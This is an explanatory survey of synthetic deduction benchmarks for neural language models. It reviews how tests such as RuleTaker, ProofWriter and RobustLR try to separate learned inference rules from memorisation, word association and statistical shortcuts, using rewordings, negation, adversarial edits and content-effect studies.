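# Synthetic deduction tests: telling learned logic rules from memorisation in neural models

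## Deduction problems and four ways to answer them correctly

Synthetic deduction tests are logic exams for language models, with questions written by a computer program. A typical problem gives a few facts and if-then rules in simple English, and the model must decide whether another statement follows from them. The program starts from a logical formula and then turns it into English, so it can work out the correct answer by itself, and it can write a hundred thousand problems as easily as ten. Very simple tests of this kind existed by 2016. The larger ones date from 2020, when neural networks began to score close to 100% on them.

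Researchers who generate problems by program can swap the vocabulary, add ten irrelevant rules or make the proof two steps longer, leave everything else unchanged, and still know the right answer. They need this control because a correct answer on an ordinary test shows little about how the model reached it. The model may have applied a rule of logic, seen the same problem in training, learned that certain words go together, or picked up a pattern such as "problems with many rules usually have the answer yes".

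### One small theory

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, illustrate their test with a theory small enough to check by eye. It has two facts and three rules:

- Facts: B. C.
- Rules: A and B give D. B gives E. B and C give F.

Each letter stands for an adjective that may or may not apply to one person, Alice. If A is "kind", B is "smart", C is "cautious", D is "famous", E is "evil" and F is "sad", the theory becomes: "Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If kind and smart, then famous. If smart, then evil. If smart and cautious, then sad." The adjectives carry no meaning in the exercise, so the rules need not be plausible, and a solver should not use outside associations with words like "smart".

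All five sentences given in the problem are premises, which the solver must take as true. B and C are facts, and the three if-then sentences are stated rules. The statement the solver is asked about, such as "Alice is evil", is the query, and its correct answer is the label.

Deriving "E" from "B" and "if B, then E" requires an inference rule, modus ponens, which the theory does not state and the solver has to supply. It works for any two statements. Unfortunately, papers often use "rule" for both inference rules and the if-then statements in the theory. The if-then statements change with every problem, and a model can copy them from the text. Researchers disagree about whether a model has learned an inference rule.

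A program can find everything that follows from the theory by forward chaining. It starts a list of proved statements with the facts, B and C. Then it goes through the stated rules, and whenever all the conditions of a rule are on the list, it adds the conclusion. The first pass adds E and F but not D, because the rule for D needs A, which is not on the list. A second pass adds nothing new, so the procedure stops with B, C, E and F. In general, a statement Q is provable if it is a fact, or if a stated rule A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → Q (∧ means "and") has conditions that are all provable.

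Logicians say that a statement follows from premises, or that the premises entail it, if it is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. This definition does not depend on any procedure for deriving the statement. All five premises hold in a situation where Alice is smart, cautious, evil and sad but neither kind nor famous, and also in one where she is all six things, so they entail neither D nor its negation. For rules with conditions joined by "and", a single conclusion and no "not", forward chaining finds exactly the single statements that the premises entail.

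Test designers still have to decide what label D should get. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the premises do not prove counts as false, so the label is False. Under the open-world assumption, the label is Unknown. The choice also affects what can be proved when rules have negative conditions. If the rule "if not A, then H" is added to the small theory, H becomes provable under the closed-world assumption merely because nothing proves A. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) gives an example where this goes against common sense. Given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, the paper's model concludes that the car is not working, because it has no proof that the car has gas. Answering "unknown" would be correct under the open-world assumption, but a closed-world test that does not make its convention clear would still count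 it as an error.

Proof depth is the number of successive inference steps in the shallowest proof of the query. B and C have depth 0, since a solver only has to look them up. E and F have depth 1. With another rule, "E and F give G", the proof of G applies three rules but has depth 2, because the steps to E and to F do not depend on each other. Adding "B gives G" lowers the depth of G to 1, even though the longer proof still exists. An unprovable statement strictly has no depth, but some datasets assign it one based on how far the search for a proof gets before it fails.

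### What goes into a test

Every test of this kind has a problem space, the set of all problems that its definition allows. In SimpleLogic, the source of the small theory, each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a vocabulary of 150. It has at least one fact and at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and no problem needs a depth above 6. Although this space covers only a small part of logic, it contains far more problems than anyone could ever run.

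A sampler has to draw some of the possible problems, and its method affects which kinds appear. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if problems were drawn uniformly from the whole space, over 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are so many more ways to write a large problem than a small one. Designers therefore fix the sizes first and fill in the rest at random. They can either draw the facts and rules and compute which statements are true, or decide which statements should be true and draw rules to fit. Both procedures can produce every problem in the space, but not equally often.

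Wording templates turn the formulas into English. SimpleLogic has one template for each kind of sentence. Clark and colleagues used three for rules, so one rule may appear as "If someone is big then they are rough", "All big people are rough" or "Big people are rough". In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) picked a valid argument form, gave each sentence a randomly chosen phrasing ("Every F is a G", "Being a G is necessary for being a F"), filled in F and G from a subject area such as football fans or chemical ingredients, shuffled the premises and added connecting phrases to make a paragraph. They kept some phrasings and two subject areas, dinosaurs and philosophers, out of training and used them only for testing. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned from just three basic argument forms to complete the conclusions of other, more complicated ones.

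The solver, which comes last, is the logic program that computes the label. Forward chaining is enough for SimpleLogic, while tests with richer logics use general theorem provers. The label does not depend on anyone's judgement or on real-world facts, and rerunning the solver after any change to the problem keeps the label correct.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and written-out steps

There are three common ways to put such a test to a model, and they leave different doubts open.

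Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on problems of the kind used in the test. Usually the model reads the premises and the query, then labels the query true or false. *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also used a fill-in-the-blank version, in which the model has to supply the missing word in a sentence such as "A ___ can fly". Researchers assemble the training problems themselves, so they can exclude every test problem. But the model trains on tens of thousands of problems from one sampler, and it can learn that sampler's regularities along with the logic, or instead of it.

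With large general-purpose models, researchers can skip this training and prompt for a direct answer. This avoids exposing the model to one sampler's problems, but researchers rarely know what was in its original training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two degrees of contamination. A model that saw training examples from the same test has practised the task, while one that saw the test problems themselves may be repeating memorised answers.

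Answering directly also limits how much computation the model can do. A Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Zhang and colleagues proved that for BERT, a Transformer from 2018, with n layers, there are weights that solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps. They built the twelve-layer version by hand, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. So a network that answers directly can carry out a real proof, but only up to a limited length. If it fails at depth 20, it may have learned the inference rule but have too few layers to apply it that many times.

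Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, lifts that limit because the model can store a partial result in the text and continue from there. Nwadike and colleagues therefore argue that written steps are the right thing to evaluate. They are certainly more informative than a bare "true", but a model can also write a derivation that had no part in producing its answer. A valid written proof is therefore good evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not a direct record of the process.

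### The near-perfect scores of 2020

Three datasets, all from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, started the argument. The oldest is RuleTaker, by Clark and colleagues. It has five sets of 100,000 questions, each with its own maximum depth. The theories had up to 16 facts and 9 rules, about people ("Alan is blue") or animals ("The cat chases the dog"), and no theory appeared in both the training and test questions. True and false answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 99.2% after fine-tuning on questions up to depth 5. A version trained only on questions up to depth 3 still got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right.

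*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) uses real-world content. A program takes two related entries from public knowledge bases, such as "a whale is a mammal" and "a mammal has a belly button", and derives "a whale has a belly button". It then adds four distractors, which resemble the useful premises but do not help, such as "a whale is not a fish" or another fact about whales. The things and properties in the 1,289 test problems do not occur in the training problems. When given both premises, RoBERTa got 99.7% right.

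*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) revised the RuleTaker problems, added an open-world version in which the answer can be Unknown, and required a proof along with the answer. The model was T5, a text generator with 11 billion parameters. On the original RuleTaker questions, it gave the right answer 99.2% of the time and a fully correct proof 96.2% of the time.

Clark and colleagues wrote that their model reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but left open whether it was "reasoning". Their results support that caution. They also trained a version only on look-up questions, where the query is either stated in the text or not provable from it. It scored 100% on its own test but 11.2% on provable-or-not questions of depth 5, far below chance, because it had learned to label as false anything the text did not state outright. Given the small theory, such a model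 would accept B and C and reject E and F. In another check, they took questions with the answer True and deleted a sentence that every proof needed, which should always change the answer to False. The model changed its answer in 81% of cases and still answered True in the other 19%.

Results on the other two datasets are similarly suggestive. In Leap of Thought, the fine-tuned model still got 65.2% right when given the query without any premises, so some of its correct answers did not need a deduction. Tafjord and colleagues trained one version of ProofWriter up to depth 3 and tested it on open-world questions of depth 5. It answered 93.7% of them correctly but produced a correct proof for only 35.1%. The scoring was strict, since one wrong link reduced a proof's score to zero, but the gap is still large. A second version, which ran the network repeatedly to generate one step at a time, got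 86.4% of those proofs right, so the weakness lay at least partly in producing the whole proof at once.

Outside criticism followed in 2022. Yuan and colleagues argued that near-perfect performance did not show mastery, and tested for mastery by rewording the problems. Zhang and colleagues found that a BERT model with near-perfect accuracy on one sampler's problems could fail badly on another's. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reported that checking only whether the query contains a negation is enough to score 94.5% on ProofWriter questions whose answer is provably true or provably false. These findings all concern particular datasets or models that are now old. The best current models are far stronger, but not uniformly reliable. On new problems in which no proof can skip a step, Juran and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, made no errors, while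 gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, fell from about 90% on the shortest proofs to little more than 10% on the longest.

### Four explanations of a correct answer

A model may answer correctly through item recall, meaning that its training data included the same problem, or nearly the same one, and it memorised the answer. The natural check is to test the model on a near copy with a different logical structure. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) does this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It replaces one character's statement, or just one elementary part of it, and leaves the rest of the puzzle unchanged.

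Word association, or template matching, also works on problems the model has never seen. The model has learned to associate "raven" with "fly", or that a query tends to be true if it repeats the end of a sentence whose beginning also appears among the facts. Nwadike and colleagues describe a similar category, which they call comprehension and place between memorisation and reasoning. Their example is a quiz question that asks where someone should go to find people and includes "populated areas" among the options. A model can choose that answer by association alone.

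A model can also rely on statistical features, which are countable properties of a problem that correlate with its label. The simplest is the number of rules. Each extra rule offers another way to prove something, and no rule in SimpleLogic can undo a proof, so problems with more rules more often have the label True. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samplers, True is clearly the more common label for problems with more than 40 rules. A model can exploit this correlation without knowing what any of the rules are.

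The remaining explanation is that the model applies the inference rule, but only within a limited range. This case is the hardest to classify because it is partly a success. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small networks to find truth values that make a logical formula true. Every network scored at least 87% on ordinary new formulas. They then kept certain combinations of operators out of the training data. The networks handled most of the missing combinations, but standard Transformers failed on even the simplest examples when "not" applied to another operator was left out. Apparently they had learned "not" separately for each operator it came with. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows how uneven such a range can be outside deduction, in a task that chains operations on binary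 numbers. Accuracy was 88–94% on chains seen in training, but 28–73% on four held-out pairs of operations.

Handling deeper proofs also takes more training. According to *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the number of training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy grows with proof depth D as a power law, roughly T ∝ D^γ. Adding "not", "or" and "for all" to the logic increases γ. A model that fails beyond some depth may therefore have the right rule but too little training, rather than no rule at all.

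The table shows what each explanation predicts when a researcher changes one thing. "Holds" means accuracy stays about the same, and "falls" means it drops towards chance or below. If a solver applied the inference rule without limit, its accuracy would hold in every row.

| Change | Item recall | Word association or template matching | Statistical feature | Rule within a limited range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
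| New items, same sampler and templates | Falls | Holds if familiar words or patterns recur | Holds | Holds |
| New wording, same logic | Falls, unless the change is slight | Falls | Holds if the counts stay the same | Holds if the new wording is within range |
| New sampler | Falls | Holds only where familiar patterns recur | Falls if the correlation with the label changes | Holds if depths and rule types stay within range |
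| Unseen rule combinations | Falls | Falls | Holds if the counts still track the label | Falls if the combination is out of range |
| Longer proofs | Falls | Falls, since the query no longer sits next to a fact | Holds if the counts still track the label | Falls beyond the limit |
| Added distractors | Falls as the problem looks less like the stored one | Falls if the distractors share words with the query | Falls if the changed counts point to the wrong label | Holds while the problem stays within the familiar size |

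The entries in this table depend on many conditions, which is why the details of each experiment matter so much. Even if all those conditions were settled, a single change could not distinguish the four explanations, because it has only two possible outcomes (accuracy holds or falls).

In the small theory, four crude solvers would all correctly answer True to query F, "Alice is sad". The recaller has stored this exact problem with its answer. The associator has learned that "sad" tends to be true when "smart" and "cautious" are present. The counter answers True whenever a problem has three or more rules. The one-stepper applies modus ponens correctly but never goes beyond depth 1.

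Replacing the six adjectives with made-up words forces the recaller and the associator to guess, while the counter and the one-stepper still answer correctly. A second test keeps the original words but uses a shorter problem: Bob is smart, Bob is cautious, and if smart and cautious, then sad. Is Bob sad? The associator and the one-stepper answer correctly. The recaller has never seen Bob and guesses, and the counter finds only one rule and answers False. The two changes separate all four solvers only when used together. The recaller fails both tests, the one-stepper passes both, the counter passes only the first, and the associator passes only the second.

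The one-stepper would pass both of these tests, but a longer proof exposes its limit. If we add "E and F give G" to the original theory and ask for G, the correct answer is True, at depth 2. The one-stepper answers False, and the recaller and the associator guess. The counter finds four rules and answers True, so it is the only solver sure to pass, although it does no reasoning. Real tests need many problems with both labels, partly for this reason and partly because a guess is right half the time.

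Real models also mix these four ways of answering. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many tasks require a network to memorise exceptions and generalise a rule at once, and treats the two as compatible. A model could recall the problems it has already seen and apply modus ponens to the rest, with occasional errors. The resulting drop in accuracy on new problems would be evidence of recall, but it would not show that the model had failed to learn the rule.

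## Changing the wording: synonyms, paraphrases and negation

A model that has learned modus ponens should give the same answer when "a bird can fly" becomes "a bird is able to fly", and the opposite answer when the query changes from "a raven can fly" to "a raven cannot fly". In 2022, Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of change on BERT models that had scored between 95% and 100% on the ordinary problems. Rewording the premises lowered the models' scores by between 10 and 99 percentage points, and adding "not" to the query lowered one model's score from 94.72% to 9.34%. Some of these numbers are much better evidence than others because of how the researchers made the problems, trained the models and scored the answers.

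### Three ways to train on ravens and birds

The study's running example has the premises "A bird can fly" and "A raven is a bird" and the conclusion "A raven can fly". Problems of this kind came from two datasets, Leap of Thought and one the researchers built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They turned linked Wikidata entries into sentences using 25 handwritten templates, which produced 4,124 training problems and 314 test problems. No test problem has the same answer as a training problem.

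They trained BERT in three ways:

- As a classifier, it labels the query true or false.
- In cloze training, it fills in a blank, here "raven" in "A ___ can fly".
- In random masking, which is how BERT learned language in the first place, it has to restore 15% of the words, hidden anywhere in the problem.

The classifier used only Leap of Thought, with equal numbers of true and false queries. The fill-in-the-blank versions used both datasets, but only problems whose conclusion is true. Their score is top-1 recall, the share of blanks for which the model ranks the expected word first. On Leap of Thought, BERT scored 13.15% before any of this training and 99.73% after cloze training. The published percentages fit a test set of 365 blanks, so 99.73% means BERT missed one.

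Then the researchers reworded the premises and left the conclusion as it was. For the synonym test, a program replaced each word, with a probability of 50%, by a random synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The example became "A fowl can fly. A raven is a fowl." They also ran the premises through two automatic paraphrasers. PEGASUS is a neural network fine-tuned for paraphrasing, and the other system rearranges the syntax to get more varied sentences. The scores, in per cent, were as follows:

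| Premises | Untrained, Leap of Thought | Random masking, Leap of Thought | Cloze, Leap of Thought | Classifier, Leap of Thought | Untrained, Wikidata | Random masking, Wikidata | Cloze, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.15 | 98.36 | 99.73 | 94.72 | 27.07 | 99.04 | 100.00 |
| Synonyms | 20.00 | 64.38 | 64.66 | 84.48 | 15.29 | 61.78 | 62.42 |
| PEGASUS | 11.79 | 64.66 | 50.96 | 83.86 | 16.88 | 49.36 | 51.27 |
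| Syntactic paraphraser | 5.75 | 9.32 | 0.55 | 71.14 | 16.56 | 27.39 | 31.21 |

A separate test measured what the models had forgotten. The researchers collected Wikipedia sentences about the same words, such as "A bird can live up to 100 years", in which "raven" should not replace "bird". They called these sentences anchors because training on deduction should not change how BERT completes them. BERT completed only 6.27% of the anchors correctly after cloze training on Leap of Thought, and 23.34% after random masking. The corresponding figures for the Wikidata versions were 41.32% and 65.70%. For "Firefox is a web ___", the probability of "browser" fell from 0.91 to 0.32 after cloze training. This is good evidence of forgetting, but a model can forget such facts and still have learned modus ponens.

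### Why 9.34% is more informative than 50%

For the negation test, the researchers kept the premises the same and added "not" to the conclusion. In the fill-in-the-blank version, "A ___ can fly" became "A ___ cannot fly", and "raven" now counted as an error. The cloze-trained model made this error on 99.73% of the Leap of Thought blanks, exactly its success rate on the original ones. The model trained with random masking made it on 98.36%, also the same as its original success rate. Both models seem to have given the same word with and without "not". Before training, BERT made the error on only 18.63% of the blanks.

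The classifier got 9.34% of the negated queries right. Half of these queries are true, so a model would score about 50% by guessing, by always answering True, or by treating every query with "not" in it as false. To be wrong as often as this classifier was, a model must pick up information about the right answer and then use it in reverse.

A classifier that ignored "not" in the query would give each negated query the same answer as the original. The 94.72% of answers that were right would become wrong and the remaining 5.28% would become right, so it would score 5.28%. The actual classifier scored only four points higher. Given these two scores, it must have given the same answer to both versions of between 85% and 96% of the problems.

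The study's appendix has results for four more models, so the calculation can be repeated (all figures in per cent):

| Classifier | Original queries | Negated queries, if "not" had no effect | Negated queries, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 90.22 | 9.78 | 18.86 |
| BERT-base | 94.72 | 5.28 | 9.34 |
| BERT-large | 98.76 | 1.24 | 2.58 |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.71 | 7.29 | 19.40 |
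| RoBERTa-large | 99.38 | 0.62 | 35.85 |

BERT-large comes closest to the predicted behaviour of ignoring "not". RoBERTa-large clearly doesn't ignore it, since the word changed its answer on about 36% of the problems, though that is still worse than random guessing.

The training data may explain why the others did. Premises in Leap of Thought often contain "not". As Talmor and colleagues describe the construction, a problem about salmon can include both "a mammal has a belly button" and "a fish does not have a belly button", and a solver has to keep track of which is which. But the false queries appear to be worded positively, like the true ones, as in "a salmon has a belly button". If so, the model never saw in training that a "not" in the query reverses the answer. BERT could hardly have reached 94.72% without using "not" in the premises, so it probably learned something about the word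 there and failed to carry it over to the query. It seems to have learned a rule with a limited range, which is a narrower failure than being unable to handle negation.

### Objections to the rewordings

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models "inadequately generalise learned logic rules". This conclusion is fair for the negated queries but much less certain for the reworded premises, because the edits may have damaged the problems.

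"Fowl" usually means poultry or game birds, so a careful reader could reject "a raven is a fowl" in the study's example. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and a random choice will sometimes pick the wrong sense. If the program replaces "bird" in only one premise, the two premises no longer share a term, and the solver has to assume that fowls are birds. If the program replaces "raven", the expected answer may no longer appear in the premises.

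The researchers trained three sizes of BERT with both fill-in-the-blank methods. With synonyms, all six models scored between 63.8% and 65.0% on Leap of Thought, and between 60.1% and 62.8% on Wikidata. With PEGASUS paraphrases on Leap of Thought, their scores ranged from 47% to 77%. The synonym scores were probably so uniform because the synonyms made about a third of the blanks impossible to fill with the expected word, whatever the model had learned.

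BERT's results before training also support this. With synonyms, its recall rose from 13.15% to 20.00% on Leap of Thought and fell from 27.07% to 15.29% on Wikidata. It had no deduction training for the edits to disrupt, so they must have made the blanks easier or harder to fill for some other reason. Yuan and colleagues note that this untrained model was less vulnerable to rewording, but its original scores were also far lower. In relative terms, synonyms reduced its Wikidata recall by 44% and the cloze-trained model's by only 38%.

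Automatic paraphrases are noisy too, and the study doesn't report that anyone checked whether they kept their meaning. For the later paper *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), the researchers had GPT-4o reword synthetic problems, checked 200 of them by hand, and revised the prompt until every one kept its meaning. Without a check like that, a score of 0.55% (two blanks out of 365) is hard to interpret. It is lower than BERT's 5.75% before cloze training, which suggests that the training tied the model closely to the original sentence patterns. But the training had also erased much of the general knowledge that BERT could otherwise have used to guess.

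The blanks also have more than one right answer. "A bird can fly" is a premise, so "bird" correctly completes "A ___ can fly", yet the scoring accepts only "raven". The researchers acknowledge that their scoring also rejects good synonyms. Rejecting valid answers partly explains the low score before training, when the expected word was among BERT's top five guesses 59.18% of the time. The negated blanks have a different weakness. Cloze training used only true conclusions, and a model can do well on those by always filling in the subject of the hidden deduction, without learning what "not" does. The cloze-trained model still made some real mistakes. Given that perry is an alcohol, that alcohol can burn and that a tree cannot, it completed "A ___ is not capable of burn" with "perry", at a probability of 0.9999. Before training, BERT had answered "tree". The benchmark in *How Do LLMs Change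 Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) includes a safeguard against counting another valid answer to the original question as a change caused by negation.

The classifier's result on negated queries holds up against all these objections, because the premises stayed the same, "not" always reverses the label, and both labels occur. Its losses of about 10 points with synonyms and PEGASUS are probably partly real, since a true-or-false answer doesn't depend on one expected word. Its 71.14% with the syntactic paraphraser is not far above the 65.2% that RoBERTa scored on Leap of Thought without the useful premises. The big drops on the blanks reflect problems with both the model and the test items, in unknown proportions.

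### Edits that change the right answer

A model that doesn't use the premises looks perfectly consistent on rewording tests, because its answer never changes when the premises do. To detect such a model, a test needs small edits that change the correct label.

*RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) includes both edits that change a rule's meaning and edits that preserve it. In one problem, the fact "Charlie is tall" and the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" make the query "Erin is kind" True. Changing the condition to "tall and round" makes the label Unknown, while "tall or round" leaves it True. Adding the fact "Charlie is round" makes the "and" version True again, and if that rule's conclusion is then changed to "Erin is *not* kind", the label becomes False. A second set of problems replaces rules with logically equivalent ones, which leaves every label unchanged. For example, "If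 Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind" becomes its contrapositive, "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall".

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on problems with "and", "or" and "not". On new problems from the same sampler, it had an F1 score of 1.00. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. On the small edits to "and", "or" and "not", RoBERTa-Large scored 0.47 and T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 0.61, while three computer science students scored 0.88 on a sample. The gap between models and students was much smaller on contrapositives, which are hard for people too. T5-Large, a smaller T5, scored 0.77 on them and the students scored 0.81.

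The models did worst on the negation edits, but one of the study's control experiments makes that result harder to interpret. When the researchers removed all Unknown problems from training and testing, RoBERTa-Large's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.83, and its score on the negation edits rose from 0.37 to 0.90, above its scores on "and" and "or". Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising when nothing follows from the premises. The average was still well short of 1.00, and the model could not have relied on simple counts, because the training problems in this control had equal numbers of true and false queries for each theory.

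In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) trained one network to edit RuleTaker problems so that another, a RoBERTa-large with 99.3% accuracy, would answer them wrongly. The attacking network could delete sentences, negate the query, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to it. A logic program recomputed the label after every edit.

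The researchers also tried two standard attack methods that swap words for synonyms. These seemed to succeed 81% and 84% of the time, but only 22% and 10% of the time once the labels were recomputed. In most of the apparent successes, the edit had changed the correct answer, and RoBERTa had rightly changed its answer too. For example, if a problem says "Mark is smart" and has a rule that begins "If Mark is smart", changing the fact to "Mark is intelligent" breaks the proof, because the logic program treats the two adjectives as unrelated symbols. A person would probably say the proof still works. Synonyms are therefore awkward for a deduction test however they are scored. Yuan and colleagues did not recompute any labels.

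The trained attacker fooled RoBERTa 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% when the same types of edit were chosen at random. Its success rate was 0% on problems with no proof to disturb and 47.4% on proofs that use three or more sentences. It often deleted a fact deep in a proof, and RoBERTa still answered True. A rule such as "If Fiona is round and Dave is big, then…" could also make RoBERTa accept "Dave is big" although nothing proved it.

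Negating the query hardly helped the attacker. It still succeeded 25.1% of the time when it couldn't use negation, but only 10.0% when it couldn't use deletions. RuleTaker includes queries with "not", so RoBERTa had been trained on them. This fits the idea that Yuan and colleagues' classifier failed on negated queries because its training data had none.

Further training on the successful attacks raised RoBERTa's accuracy on such problems from 71.4% to 96.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on the original problems. A new attacker might still have exposed other weaknesses.

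### What has changed with newer models

Paraphrasing alone still made small language models less accurate in 2025. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points on school science questions. Larger models cope better with paraphrasing. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) reworded maths problems more and more heavily, using automatic checks to discard any version whose meaning had changed. The stronger models among the four tested handled the rewording well but had trouble with other things, such as prompts containing conflicting instructions.

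The closest recent counterpart to the raven and bird experiments is Gu and Chen's (2026) *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 short questions, produced four variants of each and reviewed the results by hand. In April 2026 they tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and counted a variant as passed only if the model also got the original right. The models passed 94% to 99.7% of the variants with passive wording and 92% to 99% of those with a negated query, the change that had brought BERT's score down to 9.34%. The problems are not the same, but these newer models clearly no longer ignore "not" as earlier ones did.

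Harder logical rewrites still caused errors. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini passed 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of the variants labelled contrapositive. That label is loose, since the variant of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The full-size GPT-5.4 got every version right for only half of the questions built on stacked negations. High reasoning effort raised this share to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen count all 119 of these answers as mistakes. If some of the questions infer "some A are B" from "all A are B", the answer is defensible for those questions, since in modern logic the inference doesn't hold unless at least one A exists.

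*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models reach very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix and when it is written as "not". The meaning of "not" also depends on a test's conventions, such as the closed-world assumption. The problem generator in *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models apply the reading they are told to use.

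Many newer tests rewrite the logic itself instead of using synonyms, so that a law of logic guarantees the label is still correct. *LGMT* (2026) derives its rewordings from such laws, and the problem generator FLD×2 rewords quantifiers. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in multi-step proofs, for example from "if p, then q" to "not p, or q". Three models, including OpenAI's o3, changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems. That rate was about 20 points higher than when the models answered the original problems twice, so chance variation explains little of it. Explaining the equivalence laws in the prompt hardly helped. Some of the errors may come from the English, because people often read "or" as "one or the other but not both". Still, Gu and Chen's models passed at least 96% of the variants based on one of the same laws,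 De Morgan's, in short questions, so recognising an equivalence once is evidently easier than doing it at every step of a proof.

Newer models can also handle much larger problems before the wording matters. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a queue of people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was further forward. They also tested a version with some sentences reversed, as in "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort averaged over 99% on both versions with queues of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the mixed one. The longest problems also mixed the two phrasings in a different pattern, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

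Models that answer without reasoning are more sensitive to the choice of words. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". It answered yes to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although yes was correct for only half of them.

The same study has a version with if-then rules about made-up words, which compares "If a and b, then c" with "c holds whenever a and b hold". For each of eight models, average accuracy on the two wordings differed by less than two points, yet the model got exactly one of the two right in 18% to 32% of the pairs. These percentages overstate sensitivity to wording, because with 32 rules or more most of the models were close to guessing, and two guesses disagree half the time. On the smallest problems, which had four rules, Qwen3.5-27B got exactly one version right in only 3% of pairs and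 GPT-4.1 in 8.5%.

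## Keeping prior knowledge and familiar training data out of the test

"Ravens can fly" is common knowledge, so a language model trained on enough text about birds can answer the raven problem correctly without using either premise. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the model applied modus ponens, and careful rewording of the problem cannot fix this.

One way to measure this is to ask the question without the premises. RoBERTa's 65.2% on Leap of Thought came from such a test. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated it with GPT-4 on several sets of deduction problems. On LogiQA 2.0, a collection of exam questions with four options each, GPT-4 got 52.1% right, against 25% for guessing. On FOLIO, which people wrote using Wikipedia, it got 40.0%, against 33.3% for guessing. One FOLIO query is about which country won the most medals at the last summer Olympics.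 Prior knowledge helped less on problems written by a program. GPT-4 got 37.0% on ProofWriter, where the query might be whether Gary is red.

Researchers have used invented words, fictional worlds, premises that contradict common knowledge, and bare symbols to try to remove the influence of prior knowledge. Each of these also changes a problem's difficulty in ways unrelated to logic, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes.

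### Belief bias in people and models

People let their knowledge interfere with logic too. Suppose all students read and some readers write essays. Many people will accept the conclusion that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, far fewer accept that some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers in the second premise need not be students. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is a type of content effect, a difference in accuracy caused by what a problem is about.

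*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

In the easiest task, the solver completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Content had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for people or models. On syllogisms (arguments like the one about students), content had a clear effect on people and all five models. The main error was accepting a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. Validity affected the answers of people and most models more when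 the conclusion was unbelievable. With invented words, people and models had a slight bias towards answering "valid".

The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The task is easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. People and models both did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models. Overall, people did not score significantly above chance, and the models generally scored higher than people.

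These models are now old, but the comparison with people is still useful because it shows that a content effect is compatible with some grasp of logic. The validity of an argument also affected most of the answers. To separate the effects of validity and plausibility, a test needs valid and invalid arguments with both plausible and implausible conclusions, in equal numbers. A solver that judges only by plausibility then scores 50%, because it gets every item right where plausibility and logic agree and every item wrong where they conflict. If all the valid conclusions were plausible and all the invalid ones implausible, the same solver would score 100%.

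### Invented words and fictional ontologies

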